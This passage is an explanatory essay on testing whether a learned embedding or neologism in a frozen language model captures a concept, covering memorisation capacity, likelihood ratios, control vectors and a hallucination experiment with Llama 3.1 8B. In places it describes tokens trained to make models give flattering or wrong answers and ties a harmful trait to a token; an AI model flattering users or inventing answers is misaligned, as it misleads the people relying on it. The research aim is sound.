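# Does a learned embedding capture the concept it was trained on? How to test the claim, and what the tests leave open

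## What a learned embedding is, and what it is said to capture

A learned embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that serves as a new word for a language model. Researchers train the vector while keeping the rest of the model fixed, then use the new word in ordinary prompts, such as "Do not generate ___" or "Give me a ___ answer". When the model's behaviour changes as intended, they often conclude that the vector has captured a concept, such as hallucination or flattery. The change in behaviour alone does not establish this, because a vector might make certain outputs more likely without representing anything, and the two cases can look alike in a single experiment.

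The technique grew out of soft prompting, in which researchers train one or more input vectors to make an existing model do a task. Two later methods treat the vector as a word with a meaning. *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) trains new tokens on definitions of a concept. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) trains neologisms on answers that show the concept.

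### Tokens, embeddings and frozen models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has one vector, its embedding, and these vectors are the rows of a table called the embedding matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Sastre and Rosá used, the table has about 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. The model looks up the row for each token in a prompt, passes these vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The row for "bank" is the same in a text about rivers and a text about money, so the embedding alone doesn't determine which meaning applies, and the layers have to resolve it from context.

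The numbers in the table and in the layers are the model's parameters. Ordinary training changes all of them by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error, moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. To learn an embedding, researchers start with a frozen model, whose parameters no longer change, then add one row to its table and train only that row by gradient descent. In Llama's case, the new row has 4,096 numbers, compared with eight billion fixed parameters. The model processes the new word using its existing parameters, and its behavior on prompts without the new word does not change.

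### Training the vector

The procedure is short:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary and give it a row. Hewitt and colleagues copy the row of an existing starting word that has nothing to do with the concept ("accurate" for some concepts, "single" for others).
2. Put the token into the training texts.
3. Run the frozen model over a text and note the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next.
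4. Trace the error back through the whole network to find out how the new row should change, and change only that row.
5. Repeat with the next text, for many passes over the collection.

In symbols, with *D* for the set of training texts, *x* for their tokens, *θ* for the frozen parameters and *e* for the new vector, the training looks for

$$\min_{e} \; L(e) = -\sum_{d \in D} \sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}\left(x^{d}_{t} \mid x^{d}_{<t};\, e\right)$$

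Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, given the tokens before it. A term is zero when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is 1/2, and about 4.6 when it is 1/100. The sum is small when the new vector helps the model predict the texts, but the formula does not include the concept itself.

Hewitt and colleagues began with this loss but got better results from a variant, APO-up, which also uses the model's normal answer to each question as a rejected answer. The APO-up loss falls as the vector raises the probability of the chosen answer and widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

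### Definitions, example answers, and questions about examples

The loss only rewards prediction, so what the embedding learns depends on the text the model has to predict. For their hallucination token, Sastre and Rosá had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, then replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with the new token. One paragraph describes them as "a divergence between what sounds right and what is right". They did the same with eight definitions of recasting, a technique in which a language teacher repeats a learner's faulty sentence in correct form without drawing attention to the mistake. The model would later have to answer quiz questions or reply to a pupil, but neither collection trained it on these tasks.

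Hewitt and colleagues used examples instead of definitions. They added "Give me a ___ answer" to each of 700 questions and had a strong model write three answers per question in the desired manner, such as flattering, wrong, or one sentence long. The method is based on the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, that a word's meaning comes from the contexts it occurs in. Their new word can appear in a prompt, but the model cannot write it.

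A third kind of material consists of questions about examples. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) wanted to tie a harmful trait to a token that users cannot type, and to make the token carry as much meaning as possible. From about a thousand pairs of answers, with and without the trait, they built five kinds of question. The model has to name the behaviour in an answer, tell whether an answer contains it, pick which of two answers contains more of it, choose the change that would remove it, and describe it in a sentence. They also kept the plain request for a ___ answer. Because the model must sometimes reply with the new token, they trained a second vector for the output side. They added a penalty to stop either vector from growing longer than is typical for the vocabulary.

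How much a later success shows depends on what the embedding was trained on. A neologism trained on flattering answers would produce flattering answers whether or not it stood for flattery, because the loss rewarded them. If a token trained on definitions of hallucination changes how often the model makes things up, the result is more informative, because training on descriptions has changed behaviour. Training on questions about examples may well produce the word with the richest meaning, but it also makes some of the best tests less informative, since a vector trained to recognise a trait can be expected to recognise it.

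### The Concept Tokens hypothesis

Sastre and Rosá hypothesize that, given several definitions, the best embedding this training could find is the one that best captures the original concept.

They argue that each definition constrains the vector. If there is only one text and it starts with the new token, training can satisfy the constraint by encoding the text in the vector word for word. With several definitions, the constraints conflict. If two definitions start with the new token, the same input has to lead to two different continuations, and no vector can make both certain. Training then has to find a vector that fits all the definitions as well as possible, and on this view, what the definitions have in common is the concept.

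This is a reasonable argument that the vector generalises in some way, but a weaker argument that it generalises to the concept, because the definitions share other things too. One model wrote all 20 hallucination paragraphs, and in the published samples, sentence after sentence opens with "Hallucinations" and has the same essayistic tone about fluency, confidence and truth. A vector that conveyed only the topic, tone and sentence pattern would lower the loss a good deal. One that also conveyed the concept would presumably lower it further, but the loss doesn't show how much of the reduction came from each.

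A second difficulty is that Sastre and Rosá chose the learning rate and the number of passes by trying the token on about ten hand-picked prompts and keeping the settings that improved the target behaviour. None of these prompts was in the later evaluation, but the vector was still selected partly for its effect on behaviour. The hypothesis is about the vector that best predicts the definitions, so a success is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it would be if they had selected the vector by loss alone.

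### Selecting a concept, storing one, or only shifting outputs

If the new word steers the model as hoped, the vector may be selecting a concept the model already has, much as an existing word would. Sastre and Rosá replaced the name of the Eiffel Tower with a new token throughout its Wikipedia article and made three training passes. Given the token, the model correctly named the builder and the city, wrote sound summaries, and completed analogies with other landmarks. The Eiffel Tower had appeared many times in the model's original training data, and the simplest explanation is that the vector activates knowledge the model already had.

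Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, give this reading a mathematical form by writing a new token's embedding as a weighted combination of existing embeddings. In the simplest case, one existing token has all the weight and the new word is a pure synonym; otherwise it blends a few. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the next token depends only on the current one, they prove that the number of training examples a new token needs grows in proportion to the number of tokens in the blend. With more than a hundred thousand embeddings and only a few thousand dimensions, practically any vector is some combination of existing embeddings, so the formula describes selection or recombination only when the combination uses few of them.

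A vector might also store a concept the model did not already have. Sastre and Rosá tried this with the Austral Tower, a fictional landmark in Montevideo, for which Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a 35-page encyclopaedia article. The model picked up the general idea of a large and famous tower in Montevideo, and could joke about it and draw analogies, but it invented builders, dates and heights that contradicted the article. When one prompt called for the tower's city, the model wrote New York, and it gave Buenos Aires a higher probability than Montevideo. Sastre and Rosá conclude that a concept token acts as an attractor towards a meaning and is a poor store of facts. Their comparison is informal, with ten prompts, one fictional tower and one real one, the Eiffel Tower. The training texts for the fictional tower also kept its name in brackets after the token, a hint that the Eiffel Tower texts lacked.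 And "large famous tower in Montevideo" is a blend of things the model already knew. The experiment did not test whether a single vector can hold a new *rule*, as opposed to new facts.

On the third reading, the vector only pushes the frozen network into a state where certain words are more likely, and this push has nothing to do with the concept. Something like this can happen, since *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that trained input vectors can steer even untrained networks, which have no concepts to select.

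The concept hypothesis is that the vector makes the model represent at least some aspects of the target concept, whether by selection or by storage. The output-shift hypothesis is that the vector only makes certain outputs more likely, without making the model represent any aspect of the concept. Hallucination, recasting, flattery and refusal all have ordinary English names, so for them selection is the more plausible version of the concept hypothesis.

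### Aspects of a concept

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what concepts are, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) treats it as fairly uncontroversial that people need them to sort things into categories, draw inferences, remember, learn and decide. To spell out what "at least some aspects" means for a learned embedding, it helps to separate four.

One thing an embedding might capture is which cases fall under the concept. When a pupil writes "she like reading" and the teacher answers "She likes reading", that is a recast; "You mean 'she likes'" is an explicit correction. Another is when the concept applies. Recasting is a response to an error, so a teacher who rephrases faultless sentences has misunderstood its purpose. A third is how the concept relates to others. Recasting is a kind of feedback and contrasts with explicit correction, as hallucination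 contrasts with both lying and admitting ignorance. The last is what follows from the concept. If an answer is a hallucination, checking its source will not confirm it.

A person who has one of these aspects usually has the rest, and examiners rely on this. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is safe only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. A model might misunderstand a concept in ways no person would and still pass. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still got roughly 27% of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, where guessing would give 50%, and failed about 40% of the tasks that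 asked them to produce or edit an example. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But the embedding experiments of Sastre and Rosá and of Hewitt and colleagues used small models of the same generation, and the gaps between defining and using a concept appeared with ordinary English words, so there is no reason to expect smaller gaps with a trained vector.

The vector may also capture a concept that differs slightly from the human one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that human and machine concepts overlap only partly at best, and they warn that researchers are biased towards finding familiar ideas inside networks. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in an OpenAI model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The label suggests that the unit represents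 what people mean by sentiment, and they think it probably does not. Calling a vector "the hallucination token" probably misleads in the same way.

### When a passed test is evidence

A test tells for the concept hypothesis only if the vector would be less likely to pass it were the output-shift hypothesis true. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and it converts the odds before the test into the odds after it:

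$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{concept})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{output shift})}$$

Suppose it is equally likely that a vector captures the concept or only shifts outputs, and that it would pass a test with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A pass moves the odds to 1.125 to 1, or from 50% to about 53%, which hardly justifies running the experiment. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a pass moves the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. A vector that captures the concept is equally likely to pass either test, so that probability alone doesn't determine how strongly a pass supports the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* makes the general point that only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

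A vector fails the weak test with probability 0.1 under the concept hypothesis and 0.2 under its rival, so a failure halves the odds of the concept hypothesis against its rival. A failure is therefore stronger evidence against the concept hypothesis than a pass is in favor of it.

Ratios from independent tests multiply, so many weak passes can in principle add up. It would take 19 independent passes at 1.125 each to get beyond 9 to 1. Nineteen prompts that all contain "Do not generate ___" are not independent tests, because the ordinary words around the token may contribute to each result in the same way.

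The denominator of the ratio is the hard part to estimate. The output-shift hypothesis does not specify how strong the shift is, so nobody can calculate its pass rate from first principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, upper and lower bounds on the ratio may be enough, and controls can help to supply them. A test that a random vector passes 80% of the time is poor. It is encouraging if a random vector never passes, but this does not prove the test good, because the rival hypothesis is about a *trained* vector, which gradient descent has already made effective at changing outputs. A fairer comparison would be a vector trained to produce similar outputs without the concept, but that is harder to make.

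### When an internal state represents something

The concept hypothesis says that the model "represents" aspects of a concept, a word researchers use loosely. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort its meanings into three levels. At the loosest level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the next level, the information must also bear on the system's goals or be in a form the system could use. At the strictest level, the system must actually use the information. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, which suit different research projects. Claiming that a vector has captured a concept, and that this explains what the model does, requires the strictest level.

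*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into a test of a network's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

Her first condition is that the activations must carry information about the property. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. But a probe can mislead. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that probes trained to detect truth seem to have learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

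The second is use. The experimenter removes the information about the property from the activations, changes as little else in them as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse *in an expected way*. Harding illustrates what "expected" means with a model that has to continue "the man with the children". If the model was using the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should make it about as likely to produce "are" as "is". A switch to "was" instead would not be evidence that the model had been using the subject's number.

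The third condition is that misrepresentation must be possible. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone proposes that its activations wrongly mark "waltzes" as a verb. The test is to change the activations so that they mark the word as a noun, and see whether the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states the principle as "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent," and adopts the same three conditions.

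These conditions do not apply directly to a learned embedding, because the vector is the same in every prompt and, as Harding notes, a quantity that never varies carries no information about anything that does. They can instead be applied to the activations that arise when the model reads the new token together with a particular text. The test is whether those activations differ between a reply that recasts and one that does not, and whether the model's answer depends on that difference. If so, the model should also sometimes misclassify a text and act on the error. For example, it might misclassify a true but surprising answer as a hallucination and withhold it, then give the answer once an experimenter has corrected the mistaken state. A vector that merely makes "I don't know" more likely would also lead the model to withhold some true answers, but there would be no misclassification to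 correct.

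## What a trained vector can do without capturing a concept

The output-shift hypothesis is plausible only if a vector can greatly change a model's outputs without capturing a concept. Experiments with memorised text and with untrained networks show that it can. They also suggest which comparisons an experimenter needs before treating a change in behaviour as evidence that a vector has captured a concept.

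### Whole texts in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one input vector to make a frozen model reproduce one text. They placed the vector in front of the text, started it from random numbers, and minimised the usual next-token loss for up to 5,000 steps. For each model, they looked for the longest text on which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the vector and the correct tokens so far. They tried 50 passages from old books at each length.

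One trained vector could make Pythia-160M, a small model, reproduce up to 80 tokens of text. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose chat version Sastre and Rosá used, the limit was 1,568 tokens, or somewhat over a thousand words. The model might have seen the books during its original training, so Kuratov and colleagues repeated the test on fan fiction published after October 2024, and the limit was again 1,568. They also tested words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, to remove any help from grammar and meaning, and one vector could still make the model reproduce 792 tokens. A string of random words has no concept to capture, so here the vector served only as storage.

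The vector's capacity is easier to understand as a quantity of information than as a length of text. Summed over the whole text, the loss fell by nearly the same amount for random words as for books (about 7% less). Books go further on the same capacity because the model can guess many of their words unaided. Arithmetic sets an upper limit. A vector of *d* numbers with *b* bits each can specify at most

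$$L \le \frac{d \, b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

tokens from a vocabulary of size |*V*|. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits and 128,256 tokens, that comes to about 3,860, so the 792 random tokens use roughly a fifth of the room available.

Kuratov and colleagues also trained several vectors for the same 64-token passage, each from a different random start. All of them reproduced the passage perfectly, but they were about as far apart as vectors for different passages. In every case they examined, the straight line between two working vectors passed through points that produced errors. Training on one text therefore has many scattered solutions. If the same holds for definitions, two runs on one set of definitions could give vectors with quite different side effects, and a result from one run might not recur in a second.

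### Many definitions and the cost of conflict

Sastre and Rosá know about this kind of memorisation and try to address it in their argument for the Concept Tokens hypothesis. They argue that several definitions conflict, so no vector can store them all word for word. But this conflict adds little to the loss, which scores each token given the correct tokens before it. Two definitions that both start with the new token conflict only until the next few words show which definition it is.

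Suppose that all 20 hallucination paragraphs started with the token and then diverged immediately. At that point, the vector could do no better than give each continuation a probability of 1/20. The resulting loss is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, per paragraph, and 86 bits in total. On the same base model, Kuratov and colleagues' vectors reduced the loss on a book passage by an average of about 4,900 bits. By that measure, the conflict would take up less than 2% of the vector's capacity, leaving the rest free for the wording of the definitions.

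Much of that wording would fit. The two published sample paragraphs have about 90 words each, so if they are typical, the whole collection is a little over 2,000 tokens. GPT-5's expository prose is also probably easier to predict than a novel. The training procedure for the hallucination token removed some of the conflict too. Sastre and Rosá made 200 passes over the separate paragraphs, then 200 more over all the paragraphs joined into one text. In the joined text, each paragraph follows a different one, so the model can tell from context which opening comes next.

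The hallucination token probably memorised much less than it could have. Sastre and Rosá used plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.0002, while the memorisation experiments used a faster, adaptive method with a step size of 0.01. They don't report how much of the definitions the trained token reproduces, though this would be easy to check.

A vector is more likely to pick up the style of its training texts than to store them word for word. In the two published samples for recasting, "definition", "defined" or "definitional" occurs six times, in phrases such as "by definition" and "as a definitional construct". A vector that made these words more likely would lower the loss without carrying anything about teachers or pupils. One could check for this by testing the vector on new texts. If it helps the model predict another writer's textbook account of recasting, it carries something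 about the subject. If it helps just as much with GPT-5's definitions of photosynthesis, it carries mostly style.

### Steering a network that has learned nothing

A memorising vector relies on a trained model to turn it into text, but the experiments in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, by Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, did without a trained model. The task was to predict the next flip of a coin. In one version, each sequence came from a coin with a different, unknown bias, so a good predictor has to count flips and heads. After *n* flips with *h* heads, the best estimate of the probability of heads is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

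They took a transformer with one attention layer and random weights, put six trainable vectors in front of the sequence, and trained only those vectors, on sequences of 50 coin flips. Over ten repetitions, the otherwise untrained network came close to the best possible predictions. It also did fairly well when each sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. They also tried every possible prefix of six ordinary tokens and found none that was effective. Trained vectors did little for an untrained LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step, so the result depends on the architecture.

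A random network contains no concept of a coin or of bias for a vector to select. Gradient descent had found an input that happened to make the random network count flips. Its predictions quickly got worse past 50 flips, the length used in training. When Genewein and colleagues instead steered a network already trained on coin flips towards a single coin with a bias of 0.2, its predictions got only slightly worse up to 200 flips. A vector that exploits an accident of the weights is likely to fail outside its training conditions, which is a good reason to test learned embeddings on tasks, lengths and wordings unlike those in their training texts.

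This result is weaker evidence about language models than it might seem, because the network only had to choose between two symbols and the six vectors had 768 adjustable numbers in total. On text classification tasks, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a trained prefix on a randomly initialised GPT-2 did barely better than always giving the most common answer. It did beat chance, apparently because the prefix had learned which answer was most common. A learned embedding could also improve results without capturing the concept. For example, a vector that made "I don't know" more likely on every question would reduce the number of false answers, even if it didn't distinguish false answers from true ones.

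### What a prefix can and cannot change

In theory, a single vector can control almost anything a network outputs, if the network is designed for it. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, compare an ordinary token with a trained vector as the instruction for a one-token question. A vocabulary of *V* tokens gives *V* possible instructions, but there are *V*^*V* ways to assign an answer to every question. With three tokens, ordinary instructions can select at most 3 of the 27 assignments. They construct a transformer in which one trained vector can select any of the 27. The vector's numbers list the answers, and the network looks up the one that matches the question.

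Real models don't have weights designed for reading lookup tables. In a trained transformer, each attention layer computes a weighted average of information from the positions in the text. Write *t*ᵢ for the layer's output at position *i* without the new vector *s*, and αᵢ for the share of attention that position *i* gives to *s*. Petrov and colleagues show that with the vector in front of the text, the output becomes

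$$t_i' = \alpha_i \, W_V s + (1 - \alpha_i)\, t_i$$

where *W*_V is a fixed table of weights. The vector adds the same direction, *W*_V *s*, at every position, and only the amount varies. It draws some attention to itself but cannot change how the rest is divided. If "tomato" attends more to "salad" than to any other word, it will still do so. Later layers can react to the added direction in complicated ways, so this limit is strict only within a layer.

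They tested the consequences on small transformers. One had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. No prefix they trained could make it sort in descending order (0% accuracy), while retraining all the weights gave 85% accuracy. A second had learned four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit), but its input did not indicate which task to perform. Adding a single trained vector selected the desired task with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper network, training twelve vectors per layer produced a combination of tasks the network had not been trained on, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. The same number of vectors reached only 1% accuracy on counting how often each digit occurs, while a weight change with as many trained parameters reached 92%.

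It is less clear how far these limits extend to large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes can significantly change attention patterns in language models, and that the change grows with the prefix's length relative to the input. This is partly a different measure, because a long prefix can take a large share of the attention without changing how the rest is divided. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a follow-up from Petrov's group, proves that a prefix on one attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function, but the proof again assumes suitable weights, which an arbitrary model may not have. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prompts of ordinary tokens, at practical lengths, cannot make a transformer give every possible set of answers to a set of questions,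 whereas earlier proofs show that soft prompts can. A trained vector in the gap of "Do not generate ___" therefore has more room to encode a lookup table than the word "hallucinations" does.

On balance, this theory favours selection over storage. If a learned embedding makes a model do something skilled and sensitive to context, the model most likely had the skill already. The theory helps much less in choosing between the concept hypothesis and the output-shift hypothesis. The constant push in the equation resembles an output shift, but an ordinary word at the front of a prompt acts on the first attention layer in the same way. A vector that selects "sort descending" might be activating a concept of descending order or just flipping a switch that the network happens to have, and finding out which requires looking at what else the vector does.

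### Prompt waywardness

The existing words nearest to a trained vector can be a badly misleading guide to what it does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2, adding a penalty that kept each vector close to a word of some irrelevant text. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web and elsewhere. On average, the nearest words of the trained prompts overlapped with the irrelevant text by about 94%, and accuracy fell by less than 2% relative to prompts trained without the penalty. In one example, the nearest words formed a line of code for keeping a number within a range, and the prompt sorted film reviews into five grades as well as an unconstrained prompt did.

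Prompts closest to a true description of the task did no better than these. Khashabi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Every word has a region of vectors closer to it than to any other word, and a deep network can respond very differently to different points in that region.

This shows that a search can find such prompts, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them. The effect also depended on the prompt's length. With only four vectors, keeping the prompt accurate meant the overlap dropped below 60%, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a learned embedding, which is a single vector.

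Later work has mostly confirmed that the nearest word is uninformative. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, state that replacing a soft prompt with its nearest words gives gibberish and loses all the improvement. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), between 84% and 100% of the trained vectors in six models were still nearest to their starting word, even though in five of the models the vectors had moved far from it. However, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found that in models that process images as well as text, replacing each trained vector with its nearest neighbour, whether a word or an image patch, kept most of the effect.

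That last paper also found that what the vectors represented depended on whether the prompt named the object. When the researchers removed the name, so that the trained vectors had to stand in for it, the image patches nearest to the vectors showed the object. When they kept the name, the vectors acted as general instructions for the task. This is some evidence that concept tokens can capture their concepts, because their training also replaces the concept's name with the new token.

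Other researchers read the model's internal states instead of looking up the nearest word. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) feeds the states that a soft prompt produces into a second prompt that asks for a description of the task. The descriptions were often accurate, and they were more accurate for soft prompts that performed better. But *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that the method is extremely sensitive to which layers one reads from and writes to, and that most choices give nonsense. An experimenter who searches through all the layers for a sensible description could easily find one by chance.

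Some trained vectors may have no short description. One soft prompt in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* improved a model's mathematics mainly by making it check its intermediate results. The prompt raised the probability of "?", "But" and "Check" the most, and lowered the probability of "So" and "Thus". The paper concludes that a soft prompt does not learn a message that can be put into words. It is hard to tell whether this prompt captures a concept of checking or just raises the probability of words that lead to checking, because the change in outputs looks the same either way.

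### Rival explanations and their controls

A successful experiment could therefore have several explanations. An experimenter can rule out many of them by repeating the test with something else in place of the learned embedding.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any unusual token disturbs the model | Random vectors of equal norm (length) | Random vectors rarely produce the effect |
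| The frame words do the work | A nonsense word and the untrained starting word in the same frame | Behaviour stays near the default |
| The vector replays its training text | The definitions in the prompt; a vector trained to memorise them | The learned embedding behaves differently from both |
| The vector encodes a correlated feature, such as tone or length | A vector trained on another concept, with texts matched for that feature | The other vector does not produce the effect |
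| The vector keeps the meaning of its starting word | The untrained starting word; training runs from other starting words | The starting word has no effect, and the runs agree |
| The settings suit the tested behaviour | The same tuning for the control vectors; settings chosen by loss alone | The effect remains |
| The judge is biased | Blind human labels for a sample from every condition | People find the same difference |
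| One training run was lucky | Several training seeds (different random starts and text orders) | Most runs show the effect |

Unlike most of these controls, the concept's ordinary name helps check whether the test can detect the concept at all. If "Do not generate hallucinations" has no effect on a model that knows the word, the test may be unable to detect the concept, and failing it doesn't show that a learned embedding lacks the concept. The name and the definitions in the prompt give a rough estimate of how often something that conveys the concept would pass, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Random vectors, starting words and vectors for other concepts help estimate the denominator, which is how often something that doesn't convey the concept would pass.

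It makes sense to try nonsense words and starting words first, since they need no training. The prompt "Do not generate blickets" may make a model more cautious just because it prohibits something, even though "blicket" has no meaning. If the model declines to answer as often with the nonsense word as with the learned embedding, the rest of the experiment is hardly worth running. If the effect disappears with the nonsense word, that shows only that the vector matters, and any of the other rival explanations could still be true.

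Random vectors take a little more thought. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost at right angles to every word in the vocabulary, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A learned embedding that began at a real word and moved only slightly is much more word-like than that, so a model might ignore the random vector for reasons unrelated to concepts. A closer match would start from the same word and move the same distance in a random direction:

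$$e_{\text{control}} = e_0 + \lVert e - e_0 \rVert \, u$$

Here *e*₀ is the starting word's embedding, *e* is the learned embedding, and *u* is a random direction of length 1. Beating this control would show that the direction found by training matters, but not that training found the concept.

### Random baselines in interpretability

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have recently begun to insist on such comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which careless statistics produced apparent activity in a dead salmon. It proposes checking, for every explanation of a network, whether a random computation would have yielded an equally good one. Its suggested comparisons include networks with randomised weights, partly trained networks, and data with shuffled labels.

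*PhysSAE* (2026) looked for physical concepts in networks trained to solve equations from physics. Finding one might mean little, because a network with random weights also computes many smooth functions of space and time. The researchers ran the same analysis on five untrained networks and on networks trained for other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of those networks' scores. They rejected the more common method of shuffling the data because every concept passed it easily. Shuffling destroys smoothness, so a concept can pass that test just by being smooth.

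A random vector is probably also too easy a comparison, because it has had no training. Vectors trained on other concepts are a stricter one. A token trained on 20 GPT-5 paragraphs about plagiarism, for example, would have the same essayistic training text, optimiser, starting word and number of passes as the hallucination token. If "Do not generate ___" reduced false answers as much with the plagiarism token in the blank, the effect would have little to do with the concept of hallucination. Plagiarism is a harder comparison than photosynthesis would be because, like hallucination, it has to do with honesty and sources.

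Another control, similar to shuffling labels, would keep the hallucination paragraphs but use the new token to replace randomly chosen words other than the concept's name. A vector trained this way could still pick up the paragraphs' topic and style, even though its token never replaced the name.

One comparison vector is not enough to rule out luck. With *B* control vectors, each scored in the same way as the learned embedding, a standard estimate of how surprising the result would be by chance is

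$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With five controls, *p* is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the learned embedding beats them all. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls. Running that many is feasible, since Kuratov and colleagues needed at most about 20 minutes on one graphics processor for each of their larger memorisation runs, and random vectors need no training.

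The comparison is fair only if the controls are tuned in the same way. Sastre and Rosá, for instance, tuned their settings on the target behaviour. If each setting has a 10% chance of producing a promising change by accident, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten settings has a 65% chance of seeing at least one such change (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Control vectors trained once, without this search, would look worse for that reason alone. The experimenter should either put the controls through the same search or choose the settings by the loss on unseen definitions.

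Correlated features are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because researchers can only match a control on features they have thought of. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) trained soft prompts to make language models rate texts as human annotators had. With one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, the trained vectors worked as well without the written rating instructions as with them. The paper concludes that the vectors carry information about the task, but mixed with the calibration of the rating scale and the habits of the particular annotators, and that its experiments cannot separate these. A neologism trained on flattering answers could likewise mix flattery with length, exclamation marks and the mannerisms of the model that wrote the answers.

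A vector that only produces a correlated feature can seem to succeed if the judge is biased. If a judge tends to mark short, hesitant replies as refusals to answer, any vector that makes replies short and hesitant will seem to increase refusals. Scoring the control outputs with the same judge removes a bias that affects all conditions equally, but this bias is strongest for the vector that shortens replies. Human labels help only if the sample covers every condition and the annotators don't know which condition each reply came from.

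In their two quantitative experiments, Sastre and Rosá compared the learned embedding with the concept's ordinary name, with the full definitions in the prompt, and with no instruction. These are good comparisons for deciding whether the method is useful. But Sastre and Rosá did not test a random vector, an untrained token or a token trained on another concept, and they report no repeated training runs. The results could therefore still be due to disturbance by an unusual token, the frame words, a correlated feature or a lucky run, unless their pattern makes these explanations unlikely.

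## Asserting and negating the embedding: the hallucination experiment

If negating the prompt reversed the token's effect, that would be harder to explain in those ways. If a token stands for a behaviour, "Generate ___" should make the behaviour more common and "Do not generate ___" should make it rarer. If the vector only pushed the outputs in a fixed direction, both prompts would move the results the same way, since they contain the same vector. Sastre and Rosá ran this test with their hallucination token.

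Frame words can produce a reversal too, if any prohibition makes the model more cautious and any order to generate something makes it bolder. What matters is how much larger the difference is with the learned embedding than with a control. Write *H* for the share of answers that are hallucinated, *X* for the learned token and *C* for a control such as a nonsense word:

$$\Delta = \big[H(\text{Generate } X) - H(\text{Do not generate } X)\big] - \big[H(\text{Generate } C) - H(\text{Do not generate } C)\big]$$

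If Δ is clearly above zero, the vector contributes something to the reversal that the frame words don't. Sastre and Rosá measured the difference for *X* but not for any *C*.

### Five prompts and a thousand questions

The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The model always output the most probable next token, so its answers involved no randomness. The 1,000 questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset based on Wikipedia in which many questions require combining two facts. One question asks when a university was founded and identifies the university by its basketball team and coach. HotpotQA supplies passages that contain the answers, but Sastre and Rosá left them out, so the model had to answer from memory.

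The five conditions differed only in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's question. Every prompt included "You are a helpful assistant." The first contained nothing else. The second and third continued with "Do not generate ___" and "Generate ___", with the hallucination token in the blank. For comparison, the fourth used the ordinary word ("Do not generate hallucinations"), and the fifth put all 20 definitions before that same instruction.

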